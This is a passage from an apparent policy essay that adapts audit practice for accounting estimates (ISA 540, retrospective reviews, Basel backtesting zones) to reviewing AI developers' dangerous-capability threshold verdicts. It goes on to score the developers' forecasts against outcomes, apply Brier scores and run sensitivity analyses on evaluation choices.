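ISA 540 also requires a retrospective review, in which the auditor compares earlier estimates with their outcomes or with newer estimates of the same thing. In the United States, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, contains the corresponding rule. The main purpose is to learn about the estimator. A review can show how well the company's process worked last time, how uncertain this kind of estimate is, and whether managers tend to err in the same direction. It can cover several years if the outcomes take that long.

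An estimate that proves inaccurate may still have been reasonable when it was made. Under ISA 540, the review is not meant to question earlier judgements "that were appropriate based on the information available at the time". Suppose the insurer reserved $100 million and eventually paid $115 million. If medical costs jumped unexpectedly the next spring, the original figure may have been reasonable. But if the claims department already had reports of the increase in December, and managers either ignored them or didn't obtain them when they reasonably could have, the original accounts may have been wrong.

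This rule carries over to AI developers almost unchanged. When a model turns out to have been more capable than its developer claimed, a reviewer should ask whether a competent tester could have found this out with the tools available at the time. The reviewer can answer only if the developer kept a dated record of what it knew, including the results it chose not to publish.

### Wide ranges and patterns of bias

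Some estimates remain imprecise however well the company makes them. Auditors call this estimation uncertainty and compare it with materiality, roughly the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts. In insurance and banking, the range of reasonable values can be several times materiality. ISA 540 accepts such a range if the evidence supports it, but the auditor should reconsider whether there is enough evidence, and the company's explanation of the uncertainty becomes more important. For example, if an insurer's reserve could reasonably be anything from $80 million to $130 million, reporting $100 million without explaining the uncertainty would mislead readers.

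If managers have not dealt with the uncertainty properly, the auditor asks them to do more, such as trying other assumptions. If their response is inadequate, the auditor develops an independent estimate or range where feasible. When nobody can make a reasonable estimate, the accounting rules may keep the item out of the accounts. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence about the accounts as a whole either gives an opinion with a stated exception (a qualified opinion) or refuses to give one (a disclaimer).

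A wide range also lets managers lean consistently to one side without ever choosing an unreasonable figure, so auditors look for patterns across estimates and years. Warning signs include taking every assumption from the favourable end of its range and changing a method without new circumstances or information. AS 2810 also lists correcting errors that understate profit while leaving those that overstate it. Auditors also look for estimates that cluster at one end of the range one year and at the other end the next.

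None of these signs is a misstatement by itself, but the auditor has to follow them up. If eight assumptions were independent, and each was equally likely to fall on either side of the auditor's best estimate, all eight would favour the company by chance only once in 256 cases. Real assumptions often share a cause, such as a general view about inflation, so the true probability would be higher, and such a run would not prove bias.

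### Weaker assurance for forecasts

Unlike the insurer's reserve, which concerns accidents that have already happened, a forecast of next year's profit concerns future events, and auditors give less assurance about it. They follow a separate international standard, ISAE 3400. The auditor normally reports only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast, whereas in an ordinary audit they give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. The auditor can be firmer about whether the company calculated the forecast correctly from those assumptions, but does not vouch that the forecast will prove accurate. The report also warns readers that actual results will probably differ from the forecast.

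The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, similarly permits auditors to give either limited or reasonable assurance, the stronger kind, on historical figures, but only limited assurance on the assumptions behind prospective ones. *Chapters 14 & 16*, study notes on ISAE 3400, distinguishes forecasts, which use the assumptions managers think most likely, from projections, which use hypothetical ones and are harder to verify. Forecasts that cover a longer period are also more uncertain.

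Reviews of AI developers would be more honest if they made the same distinction between stronger and weaker opinions. A reviewer with enough access could give a positive opinion on whether a developer ran its tests as described and whether the scores were below the cut-off. The reviewer could usually give only a weaker opinion, that the assumptions did not look unreasonable, on whether the model will stay below the threshold until the next assessment or when a later model will cross it. This weaker opinion is worth little unless the reviewer lists the work behind it, because a reviewer who barely looked would also have found nothing unreasonable.

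### Two kinds of track record

Insurers keep unusually good records of their estimation errors. As claims settle, insurers revise their estimates of the total cost of each year's accidents. The change from the first estimate is called reserve development, and it is adverse if the estimate rises. American property and casualty insurers file ten-year histories of these estimates with their regulators. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented to show how an auditor might read such a history.

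| Year of accidents | First estimate | Estimate at end of 2025 | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 90 | +12.5% |
| 2022 | 85 | 94 | +10.6% |
| 2023 | 90 | 98 | +8.9% |
| 2024 | 95 | 100 | +5.3% |

Every first estimate was too low, by 9.1% overall. The later estimates have smaller errors, but they have also had less time to go wrong. To tell whether the insurer is improving, an auditor should compare the estimates at the same age, for example by checking how far the 2021 estimate had moved after one year. If nothing suggests that the method has improved, a first estimate of $100 million for 2025 will probably end up above $109 million, and perhaps near $112 million. The four errors are not independent evidence, though, because one surge in medical costs could have raised all the estimates at once, in which case the insurer may have made a single mistake.

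Bank regulators have gone further and attached automatic consequences to a poor record. Under the 1996 framework of the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, a bank uses its model each day to estimate a trading loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. Supervisors count how often actual losses exceeded the estimates over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone.

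In the green zone, the bank's capital requirement for trading risk was originally three times its measured risk. The multiple rose from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone and was 4 in the red zone. Later rules lowered the multiples but kept the zones. In the yellow zone, the burden is on the bank to show that its model is sound. AI developers could adopt this idea without the statistics by agreeing in advance how many missed forecasts would require them to justify their method or test with a larger margin.

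The statistical test needs a lot of data. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in 250 days by chance alone. If losses exceed a model's figure on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. So 250 forecasts with clear outcomes are often too few to detect a doubled error rate. An AI developer that published four threshold verdicts every quarter would need almost 16 years to publish 250.

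### How well audits of estimates work

Estimates are a weak point of auditing even though auditors have professional standards, legal backing and decades of practice. The PCAOB described estimates as among the riskiest areas of an audit when it submitted AS 2501 for approval to the SEC, the US securities regulator, and noted that cognitive bias makes them harder to check. Compliance Week reported that PCAOB inspectors often criticise the major audit firms for their work on estimates, and that these criticisms had prompted the new standard.

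PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures cover deficiencies of every kind, and inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for a typical audit is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, the rates are too high to assume that a review with full access catches most problems.

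One difficulty is that auditors tend to start from the company's own number. In interviews published in 2015, the accounting researchers Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous asked 24 experienced auditors how they handled complex estimates. The auditors mostly verified management's model piece by piece, and seldom built their own or asked whether management's made sense as a whole. Another study, listed in Compliance Week's *All Auditing Accounting Estimates articles*, found that auditors examined the risk of management bias but focused less on imprecise measurement.

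Outside reviewers of AI developers seem at least as likely to make this mistake. It is much easier to confirm that a developer ran a virology test as described than to judge whether the test is relevant to making a weapon. Reviewers may also spend so long on the developer's motives that they overlook a simpler problem, which is that the tests could not settle the question even if the developer were perfectly honest.

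The PCAOB's 2018 requirements for auditing estimates seem to have helped a little. In an early review, the PCAOB found that they had improved auditing practice in some instances without significantly increasing hours or fees. According to the Journal of Accountancy, about a third of audit firms reported an improvement, and others described the effects as limited. The PCAOB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements* reports that staff also found changes in how auditors used specialists, and no significant unintended consequences. This evidence is modest because firms were partly judging their own work, and reported improvements in practice don't show that the estimates became more accurate.

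The IAASB is also reviewing the international standard. It ran a consultation from February to June 2026, according to *International News* (2026), a bulletin from Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA. The IAASB sent its questionnaire, *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026), to audit firms, regulators, academics and others. In its reply, IFAC (2026), the global federation of accountancy bodies, called the standard a helpful improvement that had strengthened the audit of estimates. IFAC speaks for accountants, so its approval should count for less than evidence from inspectors or investors.

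### Matching the methods to capability thresholds

Most of the auditor's tools have a clear counterpart.

| In an audit of accounts | For a capability threshold |
|---|---|
| Reserve recorded at the year end | Below-threshold claim about a model |
| Testing the company's method, data and assumptions | Checking what the proxy tests represent, how good the elicitation was and how the developer chose the cut-off |
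| Auditor's own estimate or range | Reviewer's own tests of the model, or a range for one assumption |
| Events after the date of the estimate | Abilities that users or later studies find in the same model |
| Retrospective review | Comparing earlier claims and threshold forecasts with later findings |
| Estimation uncertainty | The levels of ability that fit the evidence |
| Indicators of management bias | A run of choices that all make a crossing look further away |
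| Limited assurance on a forecast | Limited assurance on a threshold forecast |

The row on later events needs care because these events can show either what the model could already do when tested or what has changed since. If users find three months after release that better prompts make a model far more useful to a virologist, the model probably had that ability when the developer tested it. If the improvement depends on a laboratory robot that did not exist at the time, conditions have changed. The below-threshold claim may have been reasonable when it was made and still be unsafe to rely on now.

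A threshold verdict also differs from a reserve because it is a yes or a no. The insurer can record any amount, and an error of $4 million is usually less serious than one of $40 million. If a reviewer's range for the model's plausible ability runs from well below the threshold to just above it, the developer's best guess may be reasonable, but the range does not support saying the model is below the threshold. The reviewer should say that the evidence leaves the question open. OpenAI did this itself in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

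### Where the comparison fails

Changing thresholds are the easiest difference to address. Accounting rules and company methods change too, and auditors already ask why. A developer that rewrites a threshold, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new biological weapons, could publish its reasons and give its verdict under both the old and new wording in its next one or two reports. This would take little work. If the developer doesn't do it, outsiders can often reconstruct the comparison from earlier versions of the policy, though with less confidence.

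Access is a more serious problem. An auditor who does not receive enough evidence can refuse to give a clean opinion, which puts pressure on a listed company because it needs audited accounts. Most outside reviewers of AI developers have no such power. If a developer withholds its test transcripts, it can still release the model, and reviewers can only complain or withdraw. Without access, reviewers cannot do much of the first kind of testing, which examines the developer's own process. They can still follow later events and run independent tests on a released model, though its safeguards may hide what it can do. Contracts or laws could fix this problem. Until they do, outside reviewers can make useful partial checks but cannot credibly claim to have audited a verdict.

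Auditors also have no agreed standard for judging AI developers' claims. When an auditor calls an insurer's reserve reasonable, that means reasonable under accounting rules the insurer didn't write. AI developers write their own thresholds, choose the tests and decide how much evidence is enough. A reviewer can check whether a developer followed its own rules, but a developer with lax rules could pass easily. Two developers could also reach opposite verdicts on equally capable models and both be right under their own policies. For now, auditors therefore can't give a general opinion that a developer's claims are fair. That could change if an independent body defined the thresholds and the minimum evidence for each. Reporting standards such as STREAM are a partial step, because they specify what a developer should disclose about a test but not what score would be safe.

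The shortage of outcomes is the hardest difference to overcome. An insurer settles thousands of claims, while a developer crosses a given threshold once. Even a short record carries some information, provided someone can tell whether each assessment was right. Suppose a developer makes ten assessments that a model is below a threshold, and all ten are right. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, this would happen about 60% of the time. If each had only an 80% chance, it would happen about 11% of the time. The perfect record is therefore more than five times as likely to come about if the developer has the higher accuracy.

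Forecasts about the worst dangers often can't be checked against outcomes. If no one builds a biological weapon with a model's help, the model may have been too weak, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody with the necessary skills may have tried. A wrong verdict would look the same as a right one for years, and no reviewer should want the test that would settle it. The developer also affects the outcome by adding safeguards when it is worried, whereas an insurer's reserve doesn't change how many accidents have happened. These problems rule out a Basel-style score for catastrophic thresholds, even with more access or better rules.

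Auditors meet a milder form of this problem, because some accounting estimates never have an observable outcome either. ISA 540 suggests that when an estimate's outcome is uninformative, the auditor can look at the outcomes of the assumptions behind it, such as a forecast of cash flows. A reviewer of AI developers can do the same. Developers could predict the next model's scores on particular tests, when it will pass them, or the result of a laboratory trial still under way, and a reviewer could score each prediction within months.

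## Comparing developers' earlier forecasts with what happened

In February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that they were close to a biological threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reported a "substantial probability" that the company's next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, which covers a web research agent, described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That capability would put them over OpenAI's High threshold, which the company expected models to cross "in the near future".

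By the end of July, both companies had applied their stronger safeguards to a new model. The warnings were useful and look accurate. But neither company had established that its model was over the threshold, and neither had given a date specific enough to be proved wrong, which makes it hard to judge how well a developer forecasts.

### How to build the record

A reviewer starts by collecting every dated statement the developer made about a future threshold crossing. Each statement must predate its outcome. Google DeepMind, for example, reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level. That prediction was correct, but it counts as a forecast only if the company published it before testing Gemini 2.5. The reviewer should also list crossings that came without a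 warning, because a list of warnings alone would leave out the worst mistakes.

The reviewer then copies the forecast's original wording, since later accounts can be vaguer. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published three months after its warning, Anthropic recalled noting that "future models" would soon be near the threshold or over it. A forecast about "future models" is harder to get wrong than one about the next model. In June 2025, Jackson reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. When OpenAI recalled the episode in August 2026, it wrote only that its models had been approaching the threshold.

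The definition of the threshold can change too. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework between its February warning and the outcome, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first it issued under the new version. In February, OpenAI described the High threshold in biology as helping novices create known biological threats, and in July as helping a novice create severe biological harm. The two definitions are probably close enough to compare, but a reviewer should point out the difference.

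To establish the outcome, the reviewer needs three dates: when the developer last judged a model to be below the threshold, when it first took precautions, and when, if ever, it determined that a model had crossed the threshold. If these judgments are right, the first model to cross appeared between the first and third dates.

The error is the time between the date a developer predicted for crossing a threshold and the date of the actual crossing. If the developer predicted December, a crossing in September came three months sooner than expected, and a crossing the following March came three months later. When a forecast has no predicted date, the reviewer can record only the lead time, which is the time between when the developer issued the forecast and the crossing.

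Finally, the reviewer judges the forecast on what the developer could have known at the time, as an auditor does with an old reserve. By February 2025, Anthropic had tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development and given its decision-makers the highest scores that any version achieved. The model had improved in every domain, and people in trials did somewhat better with it on proxy tasks for weapons work. The warning seems reasonable on this evidence. Anthropic could perhaps also have used the six sets of scores to estimate how capable the next model would be, but the trend would have been messy because different versions were strongest in different domains.

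### Warnings and outcomes since February 2025

| Developer and threshold | Earlier statement | Later event | Time between | Status at the later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (biology) | February 2025: "substantial probability" for the next model | May 2025: ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | 3 months | Crossing not ruled out |
| OpenAI, High (biology) | 25 February 2025: "in the near future" | 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High | 142 days | No definitive evidence of a crossing |
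| OpenAI, High (cyber) | November 2025: "in the near future" | 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | 2 to 3 months | No definitive evidence of a crossing |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | 7 August 2026: cannot rule it out for Astra | 1 September 2026: verdict on Astra | 25 days | Crossed |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | 9 May 2025: possible "in the next few months" | February 2026: verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 months | Not crossed, early warning still active |
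| Google DeepMind, other levels | 9 May 2025: unlikely before the next regular tests | August 2025: verdict on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3 months | Possible early warning in biology |

Anthropic's use of stronger safeguards does not confirm its warning about its next model, because the safeguards were partly a result of that warning. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to use stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary, partly to gain practice with them. The outcome is also unclear because the "next model" was two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and only Opus 4 got the new safeguards.

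Opus 4's performance is the better evidence. It clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still studying whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards and said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary.

A separate question about OpenAI's biological forecast is how much its models changed between the warning and the outcome. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, and OpenAI judged o3 itself below High in April. In July, it introduced ChatGPT agent, another model in the same family, which combined deep research with a visual browser and a terminal. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it was treating the launch as High without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. The new tools may have made the difference, or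 OpenAI may have become more cautious about similar evidence. If OpenAI's April judgment was right, any crossing of the High threshold came between about 7 and 20 weeks after the forecast. If o3 had already crossed the threshold, the crossing came sooner.

OpenAI made its cyber forecast in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and repeated it word for word in the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, because that model also fell short of High. The reviewer should measure the lead time from the first statement, since a developer that repeats "in the near future" with every model will eventually be right. In December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. This was a sensible policy but not really a forecast, since a company can prepare for something it considers unlikely. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System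 Card* then described the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

Those statements concerned High, so they can't count as forecasts of the much more demanding Critical threshold. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it cited its earlier warning about biology. Eleven days later, it still described the evidence as preliminary. The row for Astra therefore shows how long OpenAI took to settle a doubt about an existing model, and it is the only case in the table where a precaution was followed by a confirmed crossing. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in under seven months. If it had published a probability for this in February, outsiders could now check whether it expected the change.

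### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind makes a more testable forecast. It sets alert thresholds well below its Critical Capability Levels and compares each model's test results with them. If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. That assumption depends on abilities growing fairly smoothly. The forecast fails if a model jumps from below the alert threshold to above the critical level between two rounds of testing. Outsiders could observe such a jump if the company reported it.

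Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's alert for cyber uplift in the spring of 2025. A model reaches the corresponding capability level if it can cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024. The first version the company tested solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones on its new benchmark. The 6 May version solved 13 medium challenges and 4 hard ones. Google DeepMind thought a revision might reach the level within a few months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

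No Google DeepMind model crossed the capability level in the next nine months. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. Both models had reached the alert, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not provide the uplift that the level requires. This outcome is unremarkable if "possible" meant a 20% chance, but if it meant 80%, the company probably overestimated how fast the danger would grow. An early warning should produce some false alarms, and this one did fairly little harm, since extra tests and earlier safeguards are useful anyway.

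Changes in Google DeepMind's methods make the comparison harder. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the levels in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added a new kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company studied real high-impact attacks and asked experts to estimate the cost of each step, to find where AI could reduce that cost. This method matches the wording of the threshold more closely than counting solved challenges does. But a reviewer would want to know whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would also have been below the level as the company defined it in May 2025.

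The company's forecast for its other levels came closer to failing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not set off the alert for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Less than three months after the May card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reported that a stronger model in the same family might have done so, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The forecast concerned the level itself, so a possible alert does not refute it, but it suggests that a new model can use up part of the safety margin within a few months. The Decoder also wrote that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", although the threshold was only an early warning. A reviewer relying on news reports might have recorded a crossing that the company never declared.

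Google DeepMind updated its model card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, according to *Model cards*, an index on the company's website. FutureSearch, an online research and forecasting service, reports that the company lists both of its AI research levels as not reached in that card. This does not affect the cyber forecast, for which the latest verdict in the table is from February.

Developers' short-range warnings have been good overall. In three of the table's six rows, the developer applied stronger safeguards to a new model within five months, which is roughly what a reader would have expected from the warnings' wording. However, the selection of cases favours developers, because they mostly publish warnings about dangers they are already testing for and may already know a lot about the next model. The table also leaves out AI research, where Anthropic was late to recognise how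 much its own progress had accelerated.

### Outside forecasters

The clearest outside record is the survey by Parry and colleagues about the laboratory trial with novices. Respondents forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the core tasks, but the results were 5.2% and 6.6%.

The forecast of 12% for the group without AI may have been accurate, because with only 76 people in that group, the observed 6.6% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14.5%. But the forecast of 27% for the AI group is far above the compatible range of about 2% to 13%. The forecasters understood how hard the work was for novices but greatly overestimated how much AI would help, and so overestimated the danger, at least for the models of mid-2025.

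The outsiders' error is easy to see because they gave numbers for an event with a clear result. If they had written that AI would "meaningfully help" novices in the laboratory, they could now point to the AI group's slightly better results at growing cells. The questions also differed, because the survey covered what untrained people would manage in a trial, while the developers were forecasting their own models and verdicts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that outsiders forecast worse than developers.

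Forecasts about the thresholds themselves are newer. In October 2026, FutureSearch gave a probability of about 31% that Google DeepMind would report crossing an AI research threshold before the end of 2027. It based this on the company's latest results, which it judged to be well short of even the alert thresholds, and on when it expected the major developers to automate research more broadly. Because the forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, anyone will be able to score it in January 2028.

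### How little a short record proves

A reviewer could not measure the error in months for any of the six rows, because none of the statements included a date. Suppose a reviewer found five dated forecasts by one developer, and the threshold was crossed sooner than forecast every time. If the errors were independent and equally likely to fall either way, the probability of this would be 1 in 32, or (1/2)^5. This is called a sign test because it uses only the direction of each error, not its size.

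The one in 32 figure overstates the evidence of bias. A reviewer who would have been equally suspicious of five errors in the other direction should double it to one in 16. Someone who checks six separate series of forecasts has about a 17% chance of finding at least one with five early crossings, even if nobody is biased.

The assumption of independence matters even more, because forecasting errors can share a cause. For example, one new training method could make every ability arrive sooner than expected. If there is a 50% chance that such a cause pushes all five errors the same way, and the errors are otherwise independent, the chance of five early crossings is about 27%, so the run proves almost nothing. The Anthropic and OpenAI warnings of February 2025 may have shared a cause, since both companies had just trained their models to reason at length before answering.

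A reviewer can also miss a real bias when the record is short. If a developer's forecasts err in the dangerous direction 70% of the time, the chance that five independent forecasts all do so is only about 17%. With 20 independent forecasts, a reviewer could reasonably become suspicious at 15 or more errors in that direction, because an unbiased developer would make that many only about 2% of the time. The biased developer would make that many about 42% of the time, so the reviewer would still miss the bias more often than not.

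### Replacing "soon" with a probability

Reviewers can learn more from each forecast if the developer attaches a probability. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. FutureSearch will score 0.48 if Google DeepMind reports the crossing that FutureSearch gave a 31% chance, and 0.10 if it doesn't.

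The Brier score also rewards honesty. A developer that believes a crossing is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if it publishes 70%. If it publishes 90% to seem decisive or 50% to seem cautious, it can expect a worse score of 0.25.

A forecast can't be scored if its probability is given only in words. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model "may require" ASL-3 safeguards. This wording hedges twice, and one reader might take it to mean 30% and another 70%. If the model did need the safeguards, the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.49 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second.

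Giving probabilities for several dates is better still. For example, two developers might both have written "in the near future" about the High threshold in February 2025, but each added such probabilities. The figures here are invented, and the threshold is assumed to have been crossed on 17 July, when ChatGPT agent launched.

| Crossing by | Developer A | Developer B | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
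| End of April 2025 | 20% | 10% | No |
| End of July 2025 | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| End of December 2025 | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| Average Brier score | 0.12 | 0.27 | |

Developer B did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% each time, while Developer A did much better. One crossing is too little evidence to tell which developer forecasts better, but it does show which one expected the crossing, a difference their shared phrase would have hidden.

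Brier scores for rare events need careful interpretation because a single event can decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose three developers each gave quarterly probabilities for four thresholds, making 48 forecasts a year, and only one crossing occurred. A forecaster who always said 2% would average 0.020. One who said 10% for the 47 quiet cases and 60% for the crossing would average 0.013, which is better because lower scores are better, but the whole advantage would come from that one crossing. In a year with no crossings, the first forecaster would score better. Reviewers should therefore check separately how high a probability the developer gave before each crossing.

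Developers who forecast test scores instead of threshold crossings need a test that leaves room for scores to rise. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's results on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but the score could not rise another 49 points without exceeding 100%, so the company would have needed a harder test to turn this expectation into a forecast. It could have named one and published the range of scores it expected from its next model.

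The model also must not be able to look up the test's answers. OpenAI found that its deep research model sometimes came across published solutions to hacking challenges while browsing. When OpenAI excluded those attempts, the success rate on college-level challenges fell from 56.8% to 39%. A forecast of 40% would have been off by almost 17 percentage points using the first figure, but by only one point using the second.

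A developer that calls a probability "substantial" must have at least a rough range in mind, and it could publish that range. It may fairly object that nobody can forecast precisely enough to distinguish 60% from 65%, but that difference hardly affects the score.

### When the developer also declares the outcome

The main objection to these comparisons is that the developer usually decides whether its own forecast came true. It can declare a crossing it predicted on weak evidence, or avoid declaring one it called unlikely by reading the threshold strictly or waiting for more data. Google DeepMind's long series of cyber alerts without a crossing might reflect a real plateau below the threshold or a strict reading of it, and readers can't tell which from the company's published verdicts alone.

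People at the same company can describe an outcome differently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 5 February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card the same day, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached this level and was treating it as High as a precaution. A reviewer would therefore record a crossing from Altman's post but not from the system card. OpenAI had also left open whether GPT-5 had reached High in biology, where it treated the model as High on the same terms as ChatGPT agent.

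One reply is that declaring a crossing places a heavy burden on a company, and few would accept it just to improve a forecasting record. Declared crossings are therefore fairly believable, and OpenAI's verdict on Astra is the best example. This reasoning gives much less support to a verdict that no crossing has happened, because that verdict places little burden on the company. A reviewer should therefore trust a developer's record more when it includes crossings than when it consists entirely of correct predictions that no threshold would be crossed.

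Reviewers can also score each forecast against several versions of the outcome. For the biological warnings of February 2025, the date on which the company applied safeguards suggests that the danger arrived about when Anthropic and OpenAI expected. But the laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices on the core tasks, even though the models included Claude Opus 4. Taken at face value, this would mean that both companies warned too early. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because it was small and Anthropic's threshold describes people with some technical training. Still, a reviewer who assumes that developers always see danger too late would have to explain this result.

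This approach can't fully answer the objection, because outside evidence exists for only a few thresholds and often arrives after the next model does. For the rest, a reviewer can score only how well the developer predicts its own verdicts. These scores are still useful because the verdicts determine which safeguards apply, but they provide little evidence of whether the verdicts are right.

Forecasters can ask separately whether a developer will report reaching a milestone and whether its result meets that milestone. FutureSearch asked whether Google DeepMind would report crossing a capability threshold, which anyone can check. It also considered OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal the company had set for itself. FutureSearch put the chance that the announcement met the milestone's wording at 43%, largely because it doubted whether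 the system was autonomous.

A developer could prevent most such disputes by agreeing on the rules with an outside reviewer before the next model exists. For a cyber threshold, they could specify which systems the model must break into, how many attempts it gets and who decides unclear cases. The developer would then publish the probability that it will declare the threshold crossed by a given date and the probability that the reviewer will. If the first is 60% and the second is 85%, the developer has disclosed, before any dispute about a particular model, that it expects to be slower than the reviewer to declare a crossing.

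## Testing how far a verdict depends on its assumptions

A developer's forecasting record takes years to build up, but a reviewer can test how much a verdict depends on its assumptions the day it is published. In an invented example, a model scores 42% on a test of planning cyberattacks, and the developer's cut-off is 60%. The score depends on choices the testers made, such as how long each attempt could run. In a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer changes those choices and sees how much the conclusion changes.

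The simplest test is to change one assumption and leave the rest alone. The model might score 51% with ten times the computing budget, 49% with five attempts at each task instead of one, and 46% with better tools. The verdict stays the same in each case.

The verdict may not hold when all three changes are made together. If their gains simply add up, the model scores 62%, which is over the cut-off. But the gains may overlap, because a longer attempt and a second attempt can each lead the model to succeed at the same task it had failed. If the overlap removes a quarter of the total gain, the score is 57% and the verdict stands. The reviewer can find out only by testing all three changes together.

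In a break-even analysis, the reviewer works backwards from the cut-off. The verdict here would change if better elicitation raised the score by 18 percentage points, multiplying it by 1.43. The reviewer then only has to judge whether a capable user could plausibly gain that much, which is easier than estimating the model's true ability.

### Which assumptions to vary

| Assumption | How to vary it |
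|---|---|
| Computing budget | Let each attempt use more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) until the score stops rising |
| Number of attempts | Count a task as solved if any of five or ten attempts succeeds |
| Tools | Change the software that runs the model, or add search and specialist programs |
| Refusals | Test a version that does not refuse, or count every refused task as solved |
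| Further training | Train the model on similar tasks and test it again |
| Human comparison group | Compare the model with novices, graduates or specialists, and include people who failed |
| Scoring rule | Score disputed and cheating attempts both ways |
| Cut-off | Repeat the verdict with nearby cut-offs and with the developer's earlier ones |

Some of these checks take almost no work. If the model solved 42 of 100 tasks and refused six, it could have solved at most 48 without the refusals, so refusals alone can't overturn the verdict. Further training is the most expensive check, and outsiders usually can't do it unless the developer gives them access or publishes the weights.

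The reviewer should choose values that fit the people the threshold describes. A budget of thousands of dollars per attempt is realistic for a well-funded team but much less so for a novice. The reviewer should also report changes that lower the score, because trying only those that make a model look more dangerous will bias the estimate toward overstating the danger.

### How much computing budget and repeated attempts matter

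The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured several of these effects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five sets of up to 100 tasks, raised the token budget well above the usual level and let the models keep submitting new answers. Each model did ten runs of each task, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without.

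| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
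| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are rough averages because they varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because testers already give models generous budgets on those tests.

Repeated attempts raised scores on all five tests, with gains ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench they added 14.2 points, although a larger budget had added almost nothing. Even if a developer shows that its result is insensitive to budget, the result may therefore still depend on the number of attempts.

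On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 points without that feedback. All these figures count the best answer in each run, which a real user would have to recognise. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests.

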